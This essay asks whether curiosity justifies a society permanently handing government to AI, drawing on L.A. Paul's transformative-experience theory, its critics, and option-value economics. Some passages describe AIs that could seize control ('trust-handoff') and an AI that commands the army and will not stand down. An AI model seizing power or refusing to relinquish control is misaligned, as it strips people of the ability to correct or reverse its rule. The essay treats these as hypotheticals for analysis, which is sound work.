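# Handing control to AI in order to find out what it is like, and the value of the way back that is lost

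## What would be chosen, and why is it hard to choose rationally?

A transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have known without having it, and also changes what they care about. The philosopher L.A. Paul gave the term this meaning in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, where she argued that choices about such experiences do not fit the usual account of rational decision-making. Her main example is becoming a parent. Most of the later debate has been about individuals and their private lives, but a society could face a similar choice about whether to hand its government, or some other large part of its collective decisions, to artificial intelligence (AI) for good. Nobody has lived under such an arrangement, so nobody can report what it is like, and people who try it may be unable to go back.

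### What experience teaches and what it changes

Paul (2019) introduces the idea in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* with an offer from Dracula. A person has to decide at midnight whether to become a vampire, and the offer will not be repeated. They have toured castles in Romania and talked to Dracula's followers, who all think the choice is easy. A friend who was once disgusted by the thought of drinking blood has already become a vampire. He promises that the person will be very happy too, but adds that only a vampire can understand the value of being one.

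Paul gives reasons to discount this testimony. Vampires have a reputation for manipulating people, and the bite may have twisted a vampire's desires. But even if every vampire were honest, their descriptions could not convey to the person what being a vampire would be like.

In the epistemic part of a transformative experience, a person learns what something is like and could not have learned it another way. Paul compares this to describing the colour of the sky to someone who has never seen colour. An experience can do this and leave the person otherwise much as they were. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit. People learn from the first mouthful what durian is like and whether they like it, but few of them change their lives because of it.

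The personal part is a change in someone's core preferences, or in how they define the kind of person they are. Parenthood usually has both parts. According to Paul, some new parents get roughly what they expected, and others find that the trade-off between joy and difficulty does not suit them. A third group is surprised, but becoming a parent changes them into people who welcome what they find. This last group is the difficult one for a theory of choice, because these parents are content but judge by standards they acquired through becoming parents.

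### Where the calculation stops

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has a standard method for choosing under uncertainty, which Villiger (2024) sets out in four steps in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate. The chooser puts a value on each possible outcome of an option, estimates how probable each outcome is, then multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results to get the option's expected value. The chooser then does the same for every other option and picks the one with the highest expected value.

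The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates this with a $100 bet on an American football team. The team has a 50% chance of winning. If it wins, the bettor gains $105, and if it loses, the bettor loses the $100:

0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.50

Not betting has an expected value of zero, so someone who wants to maximise expected value takes the bet. Now suppose the bookmaker replaces the $105 with a prize in a sealed box, and call its value to the bettor *x*. The expected value becomes 0.5*x* − 50. The bet is worth taking if *x* is more than 100, but the bettor has no idea whether it is, so they can't use expected value to decide, even though they still know the odds and the arithmetic is no harder.

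Paul thinks that a transformative outcome puts people in this position. Part of an outcome's value to someone is its subjective value, which comes from what it is like to live it. On her account, people assess subjective value by imagining themselves in the outcome, and they cannot do that for a kind of experience they have never had. So Villiger's first step fails. A prospective parent can estimate the cost of childcare and the hours of lost sleep precisely and still be unable to assess the subjective value of being a parent. Villiger, who defends Paul on this point, holds that the unknown part can always be large enough to outweigh the known part.

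The personal change creates a second problem. Even if the parent could supply the missing value, they would have to decide whether to use their current preferences or their later ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed collecting evidence on how people's preferences shift after the experience, then combining the preferences of past, present and future selves, weighting each. Paul replies that this treats a person's future self as if it were somebody else.

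Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. Some say that standard decision theory never required people to consult their imagination, and that these are ordinary choices with a lot of uncertainty. Others say that imagination can do more than she allows. Someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, for example, has some evidence about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, also in the encyclopedia's account, describe a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe, and looking seems perfectly rational. Paul answers that people who look because others had a good experience are relying on those people's valuations and have not made the choice authentically their own. There is also some evidence against her in a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, cited by Villiger, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative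 outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

These objections seem fairly strong against the parenthood example, but they apply poorly to permanent government by AI. The mystery box works because other people have looked inside, and Pettigrew's method needs data from people who have already changed. Parents can supply plenty of testimony and data. Even the person in the vampire story has witnesses, though unreliable ones, while the first society to hand control to AI would have none. Its members would have to rely on partial resemblances, such as life under a distant colonial government or under officials whom voters cannot remove. So Paul's problem may be more serious for permanent government by AI than for parenthood.

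### What counts as irreversible delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the assignment of a task. Delegation to AI is irreversible when people cannot take back the decision-making authority they have transferred, or can do so only with prohibitive losses.

Everyday use of AI mostly leaves the decision with the user. A minister who asks a chatbot for a draft budget and then argues over it with colleagues has delegated only some drafting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending an action and executing it as separate responsibilities, and says that letting an AI act directly removes a chance to review the action first. The boundary is blurry, though, because a system that only recommends can still influence the person who formally decides.

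Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, uses "decision-handoff" for any arrangement in which AIs make the decisions in practice, whoever formally holds authority. A small example is a programmer who accepts nearly everything a coding model suggests. Kokotajlo compares the large version to a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. Even this much delegation is reversible if the king can dismiss the vizier. Kokotajlo's other term, "trust-handoff", is closer to losing the way back. It means that the AIs could seize control if they chose to, so people keep their authority only as long as the AIs let them.

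Revocable delegation can also be extensive. *Delegation Rights* (2026) covers a modest version, AI agents that act inside people's online accounts. Its test is whether the user can end the agent's authority without closing the account. If revocation does not work in practice, the arrangement starts to look like a transfer of the account. The equivalent for a country would be the power to dismiss the AI and still have a functioning state.

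At least one developer has a stated policy of keeping AI control revocable. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company says it wants humans to keep enough oversight to correct errors and plans to widen the models' autonomy step by step as trust grows. It also asks Claude to weigh how much worse an unrecoverable situation is than a bad but recoverable one.

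The AIs might return power of their own accord. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, considers this likely enough that people should not dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. Their doing so would be welcome, but the possibility does not make the delegation revocable, because people could take power back only if the AIs agreed.

Irreversible delegation also differs from losing control by accident, which is the subject of most writing on AI risk. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) survey that literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and find that authors usually describe human oversight failing to constrain an AI system. Their own definition of losing control is broader, because they take being in control to mean being able to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and reset them later. By that standard, people who deliberately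 sign away their authority lose control too, even if the AI does exactly what they asked. Unlike people who lose control by accident, people who vote to give it up need a reason.

### A vote for permanent AI government

Suppose a democratic country holds a referendum on an amendment that would permanently give an AI system the power to set taxes and spending, direct the police and command the armed forces. Parliament would keep its other powers. The amendment contains no procedure for repeal.

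Voters could learn a good deal before the vote from economists' forecasts of growth and criminologists' forecasts of crime rates, though these would have the usual errors. But they could not learn what it is like to live in a country where nobody they can vote out decides how much tax they pay or whom the police arrest, or how living that way would change them. They might stop following politics and be glad of it, or come to regard elections as a strange thing to have cared about. Daily life might also feel much the same and leave most people unchanged, but nobody could know that in advance.

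These voters would be giving up money, police and an army all at once, and a population would need those powers to enforce a change of mind.

Paul's examples of choices that are hard to reverse include joining the military, a commitment that is hard to get out of, and having a child, after which no one can make it as though the child had never existed. For the electorate, "permanent" on such a ballot could mean three different things.

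- It may be physically impossible to undo the vote. If the AI commands the armed forces and will not stand down, and no one has the means to overpower it, then a change of mind has no effect.

- It may be possible to undo the vote, but at too high a cost. The AI might obey a repeal, but by then tax collection, public payrolls and police dispatch all run through it, and the officials who used to do that work retired decades ago. How much cost is prohibitive is a matter of degree, so the boundary between revocable and irreversible delegation is too.

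- The law may allow people to undo the vote although they cannot un-have the experience. A second referendum restores the old constitution, and the voters who return to it know what AI rule is like and may want different things from a government. Paul calls an experience of this sort "effectively irreversible", even where the person can undo the act that led to it.

A delegation is irreversible in the sense defined above only if reversing it is physically impossible or prohibitively costly. Lasting effects on people do not make it irreversible, because a revocable trial, a period of AI rule that people retain the legal and practical ability to end, could affect them just as deeply. A voter who fears what AI rule would do to people's characters therefore has a reason to oppose even a trial, while one who fears being stuck has a reason to oppose permanent AI rule but might be happy with a trial.

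No government is about to hold this referendum, but AI systems already do a fair amount on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that, according to OpenAI, AI agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, though they fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The same month, *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (China Daily, 2026) covered a new architecture from the Chinese developer DeepSeek meant to make agents more autonomous.

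Handing over large decisions also has serious defenders. A writer in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the future is likely to be highly suboptimal by default, and that a handoff to AIs only has to be better than that. Kokotajlo mentions a more desperate reason, an arms race on the brink of world war in which putting AIs in charge looks like the best remaining bet. Both arguments are about results, and curiosity plays no part in them. If the alternative is bad enough, people can rationally hand over control without knowing what life will be like afterwards.

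The choice is harder for an electorate that faces no emergency and whose forecasts for yes and no are about even. Suppose some voters lean towards yes because they want to find out what a world controlled by AI is like. Paul calls the value of discovering what an outcome is like, whether it turns out good or bad, revelatory value. To get it, these voters would give up the power to change their minds. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. The question is whether wanting to know can outweigh losing the ability to reverse the decision.

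## What does Paul propose, and is wanting to find out a good enough reason?

People who cannot estimate how good a new life would be can still ask whether they want to find out what it is like, and Paul thinks this is how to choose rationally about a transformative experience. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul (2014) calls this the best response to the problem, and she develops it into a proposal later on. A voter who wants permanent AI government mainly out of curiosity needs this proposal, or something close to it, to be right.

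### Durian for breakfast

Paul's simplest example, from a talk published by the website Edge, is a traveller in Thailand who can order either ripe pineapple or ripe durian for breakfast. The traveller has eaten pineapple and likes it, but has never tasted durian. Some people compare eating durian to eating vanilla ice cream next to a sewer, others call it the king of fruits, and even people with trained palates disagree about it.

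So the traveller can't simply order the tastier breakfast. If pineapple is worth 6 out of 10 to them, they need to know whether durian is worth more or less than 6, and Paul holds that durian has no defined value for someone who has never tasted it. Her proposal gets around this in four steps:

1. The traveller gives up comparing the two tastes and leaves the unknown taste of durian out of the calculation.
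2. They redescribe the options. They can find out what durian tastes like, or they can eat pineapple and not find out.
3. They ask themselves whether they want to find out, whether durian turns out to be delicious or disgusting.
4. If they want this more than they want a breakfast they know they like, they order the durian.

The traveller can answer the question in step 3 before eating anything, because people know roughly how much they enjoy trying new food. The odds of liking durian also stop mattering. Suppose the discovery is worth *r* to the traveller, and the probability that they will like the taste is *p*. They make the discovery in either case, so its expected value is

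*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *r* = *r*

whatever *p* is. This *r* is the revelatory value of eating durian. The same reasoning applies to larger choices. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, gives the thought that even choices that bring hardship are not without revelation.

Big life choices change people's preferences, and a liking for discovery is itself a preference that could change. *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest* (Ulusoy, 2018), a thesis about Paul's proposal, explains that Paul therefore also requires the chooser to want to discover their new self, whatever its preferences turn out to be. Philosophers call this a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences. Someone might have a child out of a love of novelty and become a parent who wants every day to be the same. On Paul's view, their choice was still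 rational if they wanted to find out what they would come to want.

*Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017) illustrates Paul's full proposal with Julia, a doctor who has only ever lived and worked in a small English town. She is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot know what the work will be like or how it will change her values, but she knows whether she values new experiences and finding out how they change her. If she values these things, it is rational for her to go, according to Paul's proposal.

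A voter in the referendum on AI government could reason the same way. Since they cannot estimate how good life under the AI would be, they would ask instead whether they want to find out what it is like. They would also have to want to discover what they would come to care about after years of living that way.

### Refusing is rational too

Paul allows curious people to go ahead, but she doesn't say that anyone ought to be curious. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) says that people can refuse a transformative experience just as rationally and authentically as they can choose one. People who decide against parenthood don't know what being a parent is like either, but they would rather keep the life and the self they have. Paul thinks this is a good enough reason even if they would be happier as parents, and she objects to the paternalistic idea that they have failed to see what is best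 for them. She quotes the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy.

In *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, Blanchard and Paul defend refusal in a harder case, where it can look closed-minded. A believer tells a sceptic that he can't fairly judge whether God exists until he has opened himself to religious experience. The sceptic will gladly read arguments for God's existence, but he fears that the experience would change his character and values, and that only the changed person would find the evidence convincing. Blanchard and Paul think he may reasonably refuse the experience.

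An opponent of AI rule could give a supporter much the same answer. Two voters might have identical forecasts and be equally ignorant of what AI rule is like, yet one could rationally vote yes to find out and the other no to keep the country as it is. Paul's proposal is therefore nearly useless for persuading anybody, because a campaigner who appeals to curiosity has nothing to add if the voter isn't curious.

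### Breakfast and everything else

Paul treats it as important that almost nothing is at stake in the durian example. In the Edge talk she says that a traveller who values discovery can try durian for the heck of it, or flip a coin, and that this is "just fine in low-stakes cases". She then says that the cases that matter are high-stakes ones, meaning experiences that will affect the rest of a person's life and change who they are. She thinks people should care most about choosing well when they face one of these.

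In her summary of the book, Paul similarly says that if a new experience is no big deal, or is easy to undo, people can try it just to see what it is like and move on if they don't enjoy it. Big life experiences are "another matter", because a mistake has real consequences.

In the talk, Paul accepts curiosity as a reason for choosing a breakfast but says that the real difficulty starts with decisions like parenthood. In the book, however, she relies on the wish to discover to resolve that difficulty. The book's abstract says that choosing rationally may require people to regard big life decisions as choices to make discoveries.

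The two positions can be partly reconciled. In the reply to her critics, Paul says that people choose authentically only if they understand that the choice may change who they are. Someone who becomes a vampire with this understanding knows that they will give up life in the sun and come to care about vampire things instead of human ones. The traveller who orders durian on a whim needs no such understanding. So Paul may object only to making large choices on a whim, and may accept the same curiosity from someone who has thought hard about what they are giving up.

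This requirement seems sensible, but it does not make the reason any stronger. Someone who bets their house on a coin toss after careful thought understands the bet better than someone who does it drunk, but has no better reason to make it. Careful thought would stop a voter from treating the referendum as a bit of fun. They would still have to decide how much their curiosity should count.

Paul also says that people can reasonably try an experience just to see what it is like if it is trivial or easy to undo. Permanent AI government is neither. A revocable trial would hardly be trivial, but people could at least end it.

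### New tastes and new lives

The philosopher Krister Bykvist accepts Paul's proposal for durian but rejects it for most of the choices Paul cares about. In *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) imagines someone who can try durian without risking their own welfare or anything of moral importance. It makes sense for them to care only about the taste. Since they can't know the taste beforehand, it also makes sense for them to see the choice as one between learning what durian tastes like and not learning it. If they are curious, they try it.

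Larger choices are rarely this safe. A war might be unjust, and becoming a vampire means drinking blood. Having a child can damage a career, and it creates a person who may have descendants. Bykvist mentions the argument that an extra child may have the largest carbon footprint of any choice a person makes. He also says that "I wanted to know how it tastes" is an acceptable reason for eating durian, but someone who said they joined a war to find out how fighting feels would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed.

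Bykvist reads Paul's method as meant for cases where people can set aside objective values such as morality and prudence, perhaps because the options are about equal on them. He doubts that many life-changing decisions are like that.

Paul replies that she never meant to put objective values aside. She agrees that moral values should play a role in who people choose to become, but she claims that they often do not decide the matter. She describes a man, blind from birth, who is considering an operation to gain sight. It would let him watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would lose much of his ability to get around by hearing and touch, and his new sight would not make up for this. Moral values don't settle which he should choose. He wants to know what each life would be like, because he will have to give one of them up for good.

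This reply answers the charge of frivolity, since there is nothing self-absorbed about a man wanting to know what he would be losing. But it is a weaker defense of the proposal itself. The blind man wants to know how the two lives compare so that he can choose between them. If he has the operation to find out, he can compare them only after he has lost his old abilities.

The forecasts for yes and no in the referendum are about even, which seems to suit Paul's reply, but they are forecasts of things like growth and crime. Whether people ought to live under a ruler they cannot remove is a moral question, and voters who think the answer is clearly no will not regard the two options as equal just because the economists do. Bykvist's condition therefore holds only for voters who also have no strong view on that question.

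### Wanting to know and enjoying the knowledge

There is also some doubt about what kind of value revelatory value is. If it is a subjective value, which depends on what it is like to live through an outcome, then making the discovery must itself feel like something, and the chooser must care about that feeling. Bykvist thinks this misdescribes curiosity. Someone curious about durian wants to know how it tastes, but doesn't usually care how it feels to know this. Bykvist says he doesn't care about that feeling himself. He also questions whether knowing has any feel of its own, apart from the feel of the thing known.

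Paul's proposal would not help people who are indifferent to such feelings. She could say that rationality requires people to care about these feelings, but Bykvist finds that very implausible, and parents don't teach their children any such requirement.

Even if discoveries do have a feel and people do care about it, a chooser would need to know in advance how a particular discovery will feel. Bykvist has both tasted vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, and become a parent, and he reports that discovering what each was like felt quite different. Earlier discoveries may therefore be a poor guide to how the next one will feel, in which case the chooser still lacks the knowledge they need to choose.

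Paul could answer that all discoveries have something in common, so people can estimate the value of a new one from those they have already made. But people could estimate the value of the experience itself in the same way. Most prospective parents have already gone without sleep, loved someone and felt devoted to a person who needed them. If that is enough for a rough estimate of the value of parenthood, they don't need to appeal to the value of discovering what it is like.

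Villiger reports that Paul's solution has found little favour, and names Agnes Callard, Antti Kauppinen and Richard Pettigrew among its critics, along with Bykvist and his co-author H. Orri Stefánsson. The survey presents the problem about revelatory value as a dilemma:

- If revelatory value depends on how the discovery feels, it is a kind of subjective value, and nobody can know it until the experience has begun.

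- If it does not depend on how the discovery feels, and is something like the value of having a wider range of experiences, then people can know it beforehand. But it then belongs with other values that people can know beforehand, such as a higher salary, and Paul says that those cannot settle a transformative choice on their own.

Paul says this because the unknown subjective value might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything known. An example with invented numbers shows why this is awkward for her. Suppose a prospective parent adds up the effects of having a child that they can forecast, and the total is −10 compared with staying childless, mostly because of money and sleep. Finding out what parenthood is like is worth 15 to them. That makes +5, so they should have the child if nothing else counts. But the subjective value of being a parent, *S*, also counts, so the real total is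 5 + *S*.

Paul would object to a decision based on the −10 alone, because *S* might be −200 or +200. But an *S* of that size would outweigh the 15 for discovery just as easily. Although the discovery is certain, 15 is still small next to a possible −200. And if the parent may ignore *S* because they know nothing about it, they could have ignored it from the start. In that case, they never needed the idea of discovery to make a rational choice possible, and their curiosity is just one more value to add up. According to Villiger, nobody has yet explained why the unknown value should be able to outweigh other known values but not revelatory value.

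Besides arguing that subjective value might outweigh everything else, Paul defends its importance by appealing to culture. In a passage Villiger quotes, she says that members of affluent Western societies who dispense with subjective values reject a central part of how their culture thinks about such choices. In her opening chapter, she also says that people could decide whether to have children by looking only at impersonal facts about how parents in general respond, but they would no longer be making the decision they cared about.

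Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, stress that Paul's conclusion depends on this assumption about culture. On her account, transformative choices cannot be rational if people are supposed to choose in the way she takes to be the cultural norm. Bykvist doubts that it is the norm. He imagines a crystal ball that shows a man how happy and wealthy he will be as a parent, how his career will go, how pleasant his life will be and how happy his child will be. If the man still felt unable to assess parenthood because he did not know its exact texture, Bykvist would call him a "texture fetishist". Bykvist thinks such people are rare.

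Paul rejects the label "texture fetishist". She says that when a choice is easy and people don't have to give up anything central to who they are, what it feels like may be a superficial detail, but when they do, they want to understand what they will lose forever. If that makes someone a texture fetishist, she argues, the label also applies to everyone who refuses to ignore human feelings.

Paul seems right that it matters what a life is like to live, and that the man with the crystal ball could sensibly want to know more. But her defence makes the dilemma worse, because the more it matters what a life is like, the stranger it is to choose that life in order to find out what it is like. Her appeal to culture also applies poorly to a referendum. Many people in Western countries think having children is a personal decision that depends largely on what life would be like for them, but they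 are less likely to think this about who should command the army.

Bykvist suggests a simpler account, on which revelatory value is just the value of something a person wants to know, whether for its own sake or for some further purpose. Someone might try durian to be able to recommend it to friends, or to be seen as a daredevil. Before they choose, people can know how much they want to find something out, so the difficulty about unknown feelings disappears. They can then weigh curiosity against morality and prudence as they weigh anything else. Bykvist says this would be a radical break from Paul's framework, since it removes the need to redescribe the choice.

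On this account, voters should ask themselves why they want to know what AI rule is like. Some may want to know out of curiosity, which permanent AI rule would satisfy. Others may want to know so that they can decide whether to keep AI rule, but if it is permanent, they can't use what they learn to make that decision.

### Choosing between two unknowns

A taste for discovery can be a reason to choose something new over something familiar. It is less clear how it helps when both options are new. If the Thai café runs out of pineapple and offers another fruit the traveller has never eaten, they will discover something whichever they order, so their love of discovery gives them no reason to prefer either. Blanchard and Paul describe a student choosing between graduate school in philosophy and in theology, who is gambling either way on what kind of person they will become.

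According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard's version of this objection is that Paul gives no way to value different revelations differently. Ulusoy agrees, and adds that a taste for discovery contains too little information about the particular experience. Someone very eager for new experiences seems to have as much reason to join a war as to have a child.

Paul thinks that people can choose between discoveries. In the reply to her critics, she says that someone deciding whether to have a child has to ask which future self they want to discover. So she might say that curiosity is about particular things, and that a person can be very curious about parenthood but not at all curious about war.

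That is true of how people feel, but the reason for the difference matters. If they are more curious about parenthood because they expect to like it better, they are relying on the value that Paul says they cannot know. If they are more curious because they already love children, that love is a reason for having a child, and curiosity adds little.

Callard's own view uses reasons of this last sort. She calls them proleptic reasons, and a person acts on them before fully understanding them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of someone who signs up for a music appreciation class. They must already care somewhat about classical music, but they don't yet grasp its value, and they take the class to learn. Because they have some idea of what they are after, they have a reason to take this class and not one on wine. A voter might similarly have noticed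 that they like dealing with an impartial official more than with a politician, and hope that AI rule would offer something better of the same kind. Their idea of that good would be dim, but it would give them a more specific reason than wanting to see what happens.

The objection about two unknowns may apply to the referendum even though one option is to leave things as they are, because a country that votes no may still change. Paul mentions in passing that an AI able to surpass humans in everything would bring many "known unknowns", meaning things people know they don't know. If other countries build such systems, or if elected ministers come to rely on them for advice, life after a no vote could also be unlike anything the country's citizens have experienced.

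Every transformative choice also prevents some discoveries. Paul takes up a suggestion by the psychologists John McCoy and Tomer Ullman about why real decisions of this kind are so agonising when imaginary ones are fun. They suggest that the chooser has to give up possible future selves without having seen what any of them would be like. A country that adopted permanent AI rule would never find out how its democracy would have developed, which a curious voter might also want to know.

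### What a person already cares about

McQueen objects that Paul directs people's attention to the wrong place. McQueen first separates two versions of Paul's proposal. In the strong version, the only rational reason to choose a transformative experience is to find out what it is like. In the weak version, that is the only reason available to people who want to decide by what the outcome would be like, but people may have other kinds of reasons. Paul accepts the weak version. She allows, for example, that a queen could rationally have a child because the throne needs an heir. McQueen still worries that Paul's emphasis on lived experience pushes readers towards the strong version.

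McQueen instead starts from a person's practical identity, which consists of the values, commitments and social roles they endorse. Someone who values friendship will miss a football match to sit with a friend whose mother has died, without working out which evening would feel better. Similarly, if Julia is committed to being a doctor and to helping people in need, she has good reason to go to Syria, whatever the work turns out to be like and whether or not she is curious about it.

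According to Villiger, Kauppinen goes further and holds that subjective value is generally irrelevant to life choices, and that people should instead base them on something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. Villiger disagrees and sides with Paul about how much weight the unknown part should have.

A defender of Paul can reply to McQueen that an experience may change the identity someone is relying on. Someone who has always enjoyed babysitting could become a parent and discover that it means little to them. McQueen answers that this need not matter to someone who wants their decision to express what they value now. People often admire those who act on their commitments without asking how they will feel later.

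This answer is good for Julia, who can come home if she finds that she has changed. It is weaker for someone who must live with the result for fifty years. But in the referendum, both considerations seem to count against voting yes. A voter committed to self-government has a reason to vote no whatever AI rule feels like, and if they fear their commitments might change, they have a reason to keep the power to act on the new ones. Other commitments could favor voting yes. A voter who cares most about the poor, and believes an AI would treat them more fairly than parliament does, has a serious reason to vote yes, but that reason isn't curiosity.

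McQueen also has a moral objection. If an expectant mother said she became pregnant to find out what it would be like to be a parent, her answer would be unsatisfactory. People would expect her to mention wanting to love and care for a child. A husband or wife who asks "why did you marry me?" will not be pleased to hear "to find out what it would be like". McQueen thinks that people whose choices change others' lives should have reasons that those others could accept.

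The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply that Paul could make. A woman who had a child purely because she expected it to make her happy would be open to the same criticism, so the objection doesn't apply only to discovery. That seems correct, but it doesn't justify voting out of curiosity. It means that neither curiosity nor self-interest is a good enough reason when other people bear the consequences. Paul leaves this question open in her Edge talk, where she says she is not concerned with morality and lacks the expertise to discuss it. Setting morality aside is reasonable when the example is an imaginary vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals, but not when a voter is deciding who will direct the police, especially since those who vote no will have to live under the result too.

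### How much curiosity can count for

None of these objections shows that curiosity is a bad reason. Bykvist treats it as one value to be weighed against others, and McQueen gives it a small part in most large decisions. Paul's weak version requires no more than this. It is less clear how small that part should be. Ulusoy imagines a spaceship leaving Earth to search for new planets and asks who would join the crew. Someone who volunteered mainly from a longing to know what it was like would be taking a great risk, but with their own life, and it is hard to show that they would be irrational. Bykvist's account sets no limit on how much a person may care about knowing something, so the limits come from what else is at stake and who else is affected.

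McQueen allows curiosity a larger role when someone is deeply torn. A person who values both family life and solitary travel may have good reasons for and against having a child, and can then let their liking for new experiences break the tie. Ruth Chang makes a different suggestion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When a person's existing reasons leave a choice open, they can commit to one option by an act of will, which gives them an additional reason to choose it. This would be harder for an electorate than for an individual, because its millions of members disagree.

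Curiosity could probably do no more than break a tie in the referendum, so the other considerations have to be evenly balanced first. The forecasts of growth and crime may be even, but they leave out any commitment the voter has to self-government and the fact that a yes vote is permanent. If the voter values being able to reverse the decision, options that were otherwise equal are no longer tied, and no is ahead. Curiosity would then favor a yes vote only if it was worth more to them than the ability to change course.

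Voters who reject AI rule might still be able to find out later what it is like. Paul says that people who decide against parenthood choose to keep their current lives "at least for the time being", and many of them could still have a child later. In the vampire story a refusal is final, because Dracula will not repeat the offer. The referendum is more like parenthood. A country that votes no can vote again in ten years, when it may know more about how AI systems behave. If it votes yes, it finds out sooner but cannot vote again. A curious voter may therefore be choosing between finding out now and keeping the chance to find out later, and Paul's question of whether they want to find out does not help them make that choice.

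## How do economists price the loss of a way back?

Economists have studied irreversible decisions, mostly about land, since the 1970s, and they can calculate what it is worth to be able to decide later. Their methods need someone to supply numbers for how good or bad a new life might be, but nobody has to imagine living it.

### Building on wild land

Suppose a developer wants to build on a tract of wild land whose plants might contain a useful medicine. Standard cost-benefit analysis deals with the uncertainty by averaging. The analyst adds up the expected benefits of building, subtracts the expected costs, including the lost value of the wild land, and approves the project if the result, called the net present value, is positive.

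Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that in some important cases, uncertainty about environmental costs reduces a project's net benefit, so an efficient policy would restrict the project. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

They note that if the land stays wild this year and research finds nothing useful in it, the developer can still build next year. But if the developer builds this year and researchers then discover that the plants were valuable, nobody can restore the land. Building now gives up the chance to use later research, and the averages leave out that loss. Even a project with a positive net present value can be worth less than the chance to decide about it next year.

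The prospect of better research is a reason to delay building that can't be undone, even if the research may well favor building. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, gives the example of tropical rainforest, where people know the value of timber and farmland much better than the value of an intact ecosystem. The chance to learn more is a reason to conserve more forest now, even though the research might find that forests are less valuable than people think.

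Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the idea to a wild perennial relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. They still calculate an option value of $0.328 billion, and conclude that nobody should develop the land now unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

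Arrow and Fisher's reason for waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because they assumed a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome. So a voter can't dismiss the argument for waiting before handing control to AI as timidity. Burton Weisbrod had introduced an older concept, also called option value, in 1964. It refers to the extra value, beyond expected benefits, that people place on keeping something available when they are unsure about future demand or supply. According to Graham-Tomasi, later research traced that extra value to risk aversion.

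### The choice in symbols

W. Michael Hanemann put the argument into a simple two-period model, which applies to the referendum once the choices are relabelled. Let *d* be 1 if the country delegates to AI in the first period and 0 if it doesn't. If *d* is 1, the AI also governs in the second period, whatever people have learned by then. If *d* is 0, the country chooses again in the second period.

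*B*₁(*d*) is the expected benefit in the first period. *B*₂(*x*, θ) is the benefit in the second, where *x* is 1 under AI rule and 0 under self-government, and θ is what people don't yet know about how good AI rule is. E means expected value.

Suppose first that no news about θ will arrive before the second choice. Call the value of each option *N*:

*N*(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]}

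*N*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)]

Now suppose that people will learn θ before the second choice. Call the values *L*:

*L*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}]

*L*(1) = *N*(1)

News changes the value of waiting only by swapping the order of "max" and "E". Without news, people average each option over the possibilities and then pick the one with the better average. With news, they pick the better option in each case, and the value of waiting is the average of those picks. This value is never lower than it is without news, and it is higher if the best choice depends on θ. Delegating is worth the same with or without news, because people who have delegated can't use the news.

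Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of waiting:

quasi-option value = *L*(0) − *N*(0)

Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on developing the land. Researchers find out whether a plant is medicinal by studying it, and destroying its habitat would not help them. For AI rule, this would mean that people can learn while they wait, for example from safety research or from the record of AI systems in smaller jobs. But people may be able to learn some facts about AI rule only by living under it, which would change the argument.

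### The referendum in numbers

Let self-government be worth 0 per period, as a baseline. AI rule is worth +10 per period with probability 0.6 and −10 per period with probability 0.4, and it is equally good or bad in both periods. There are two periods, and the second counts as much as the first. These figures are invented, but they are enough to compare three courses:

- If the country delegates now, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 in each period, which makes 4 in total.
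- If it waits one period, learns nothing and then delegates, it gets 0 in the first period and expects 2 in the second, for a total of 2.
- If it waits one period, learns the truth and then decides, it gets 0 in the first period. In the second, it delegates if AI rule is good and keeps self-government if AI rule is bad, so it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Permanent AI rule has an expected value of 4 and waiting and learning has an expected value of 6, so a voter should vote no for now, even though AI rule is more likely to be good than bad. A voter who compares permanent AI rule only with never having it, which is worth 0, would vote yes.

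The quasi-option value is 6 − 2 = 4, the amount that learning adds if the country waits. The real option value is 6 − 4 = 2, the net gain from being able to postpone the decision instead of having to decide now or never.

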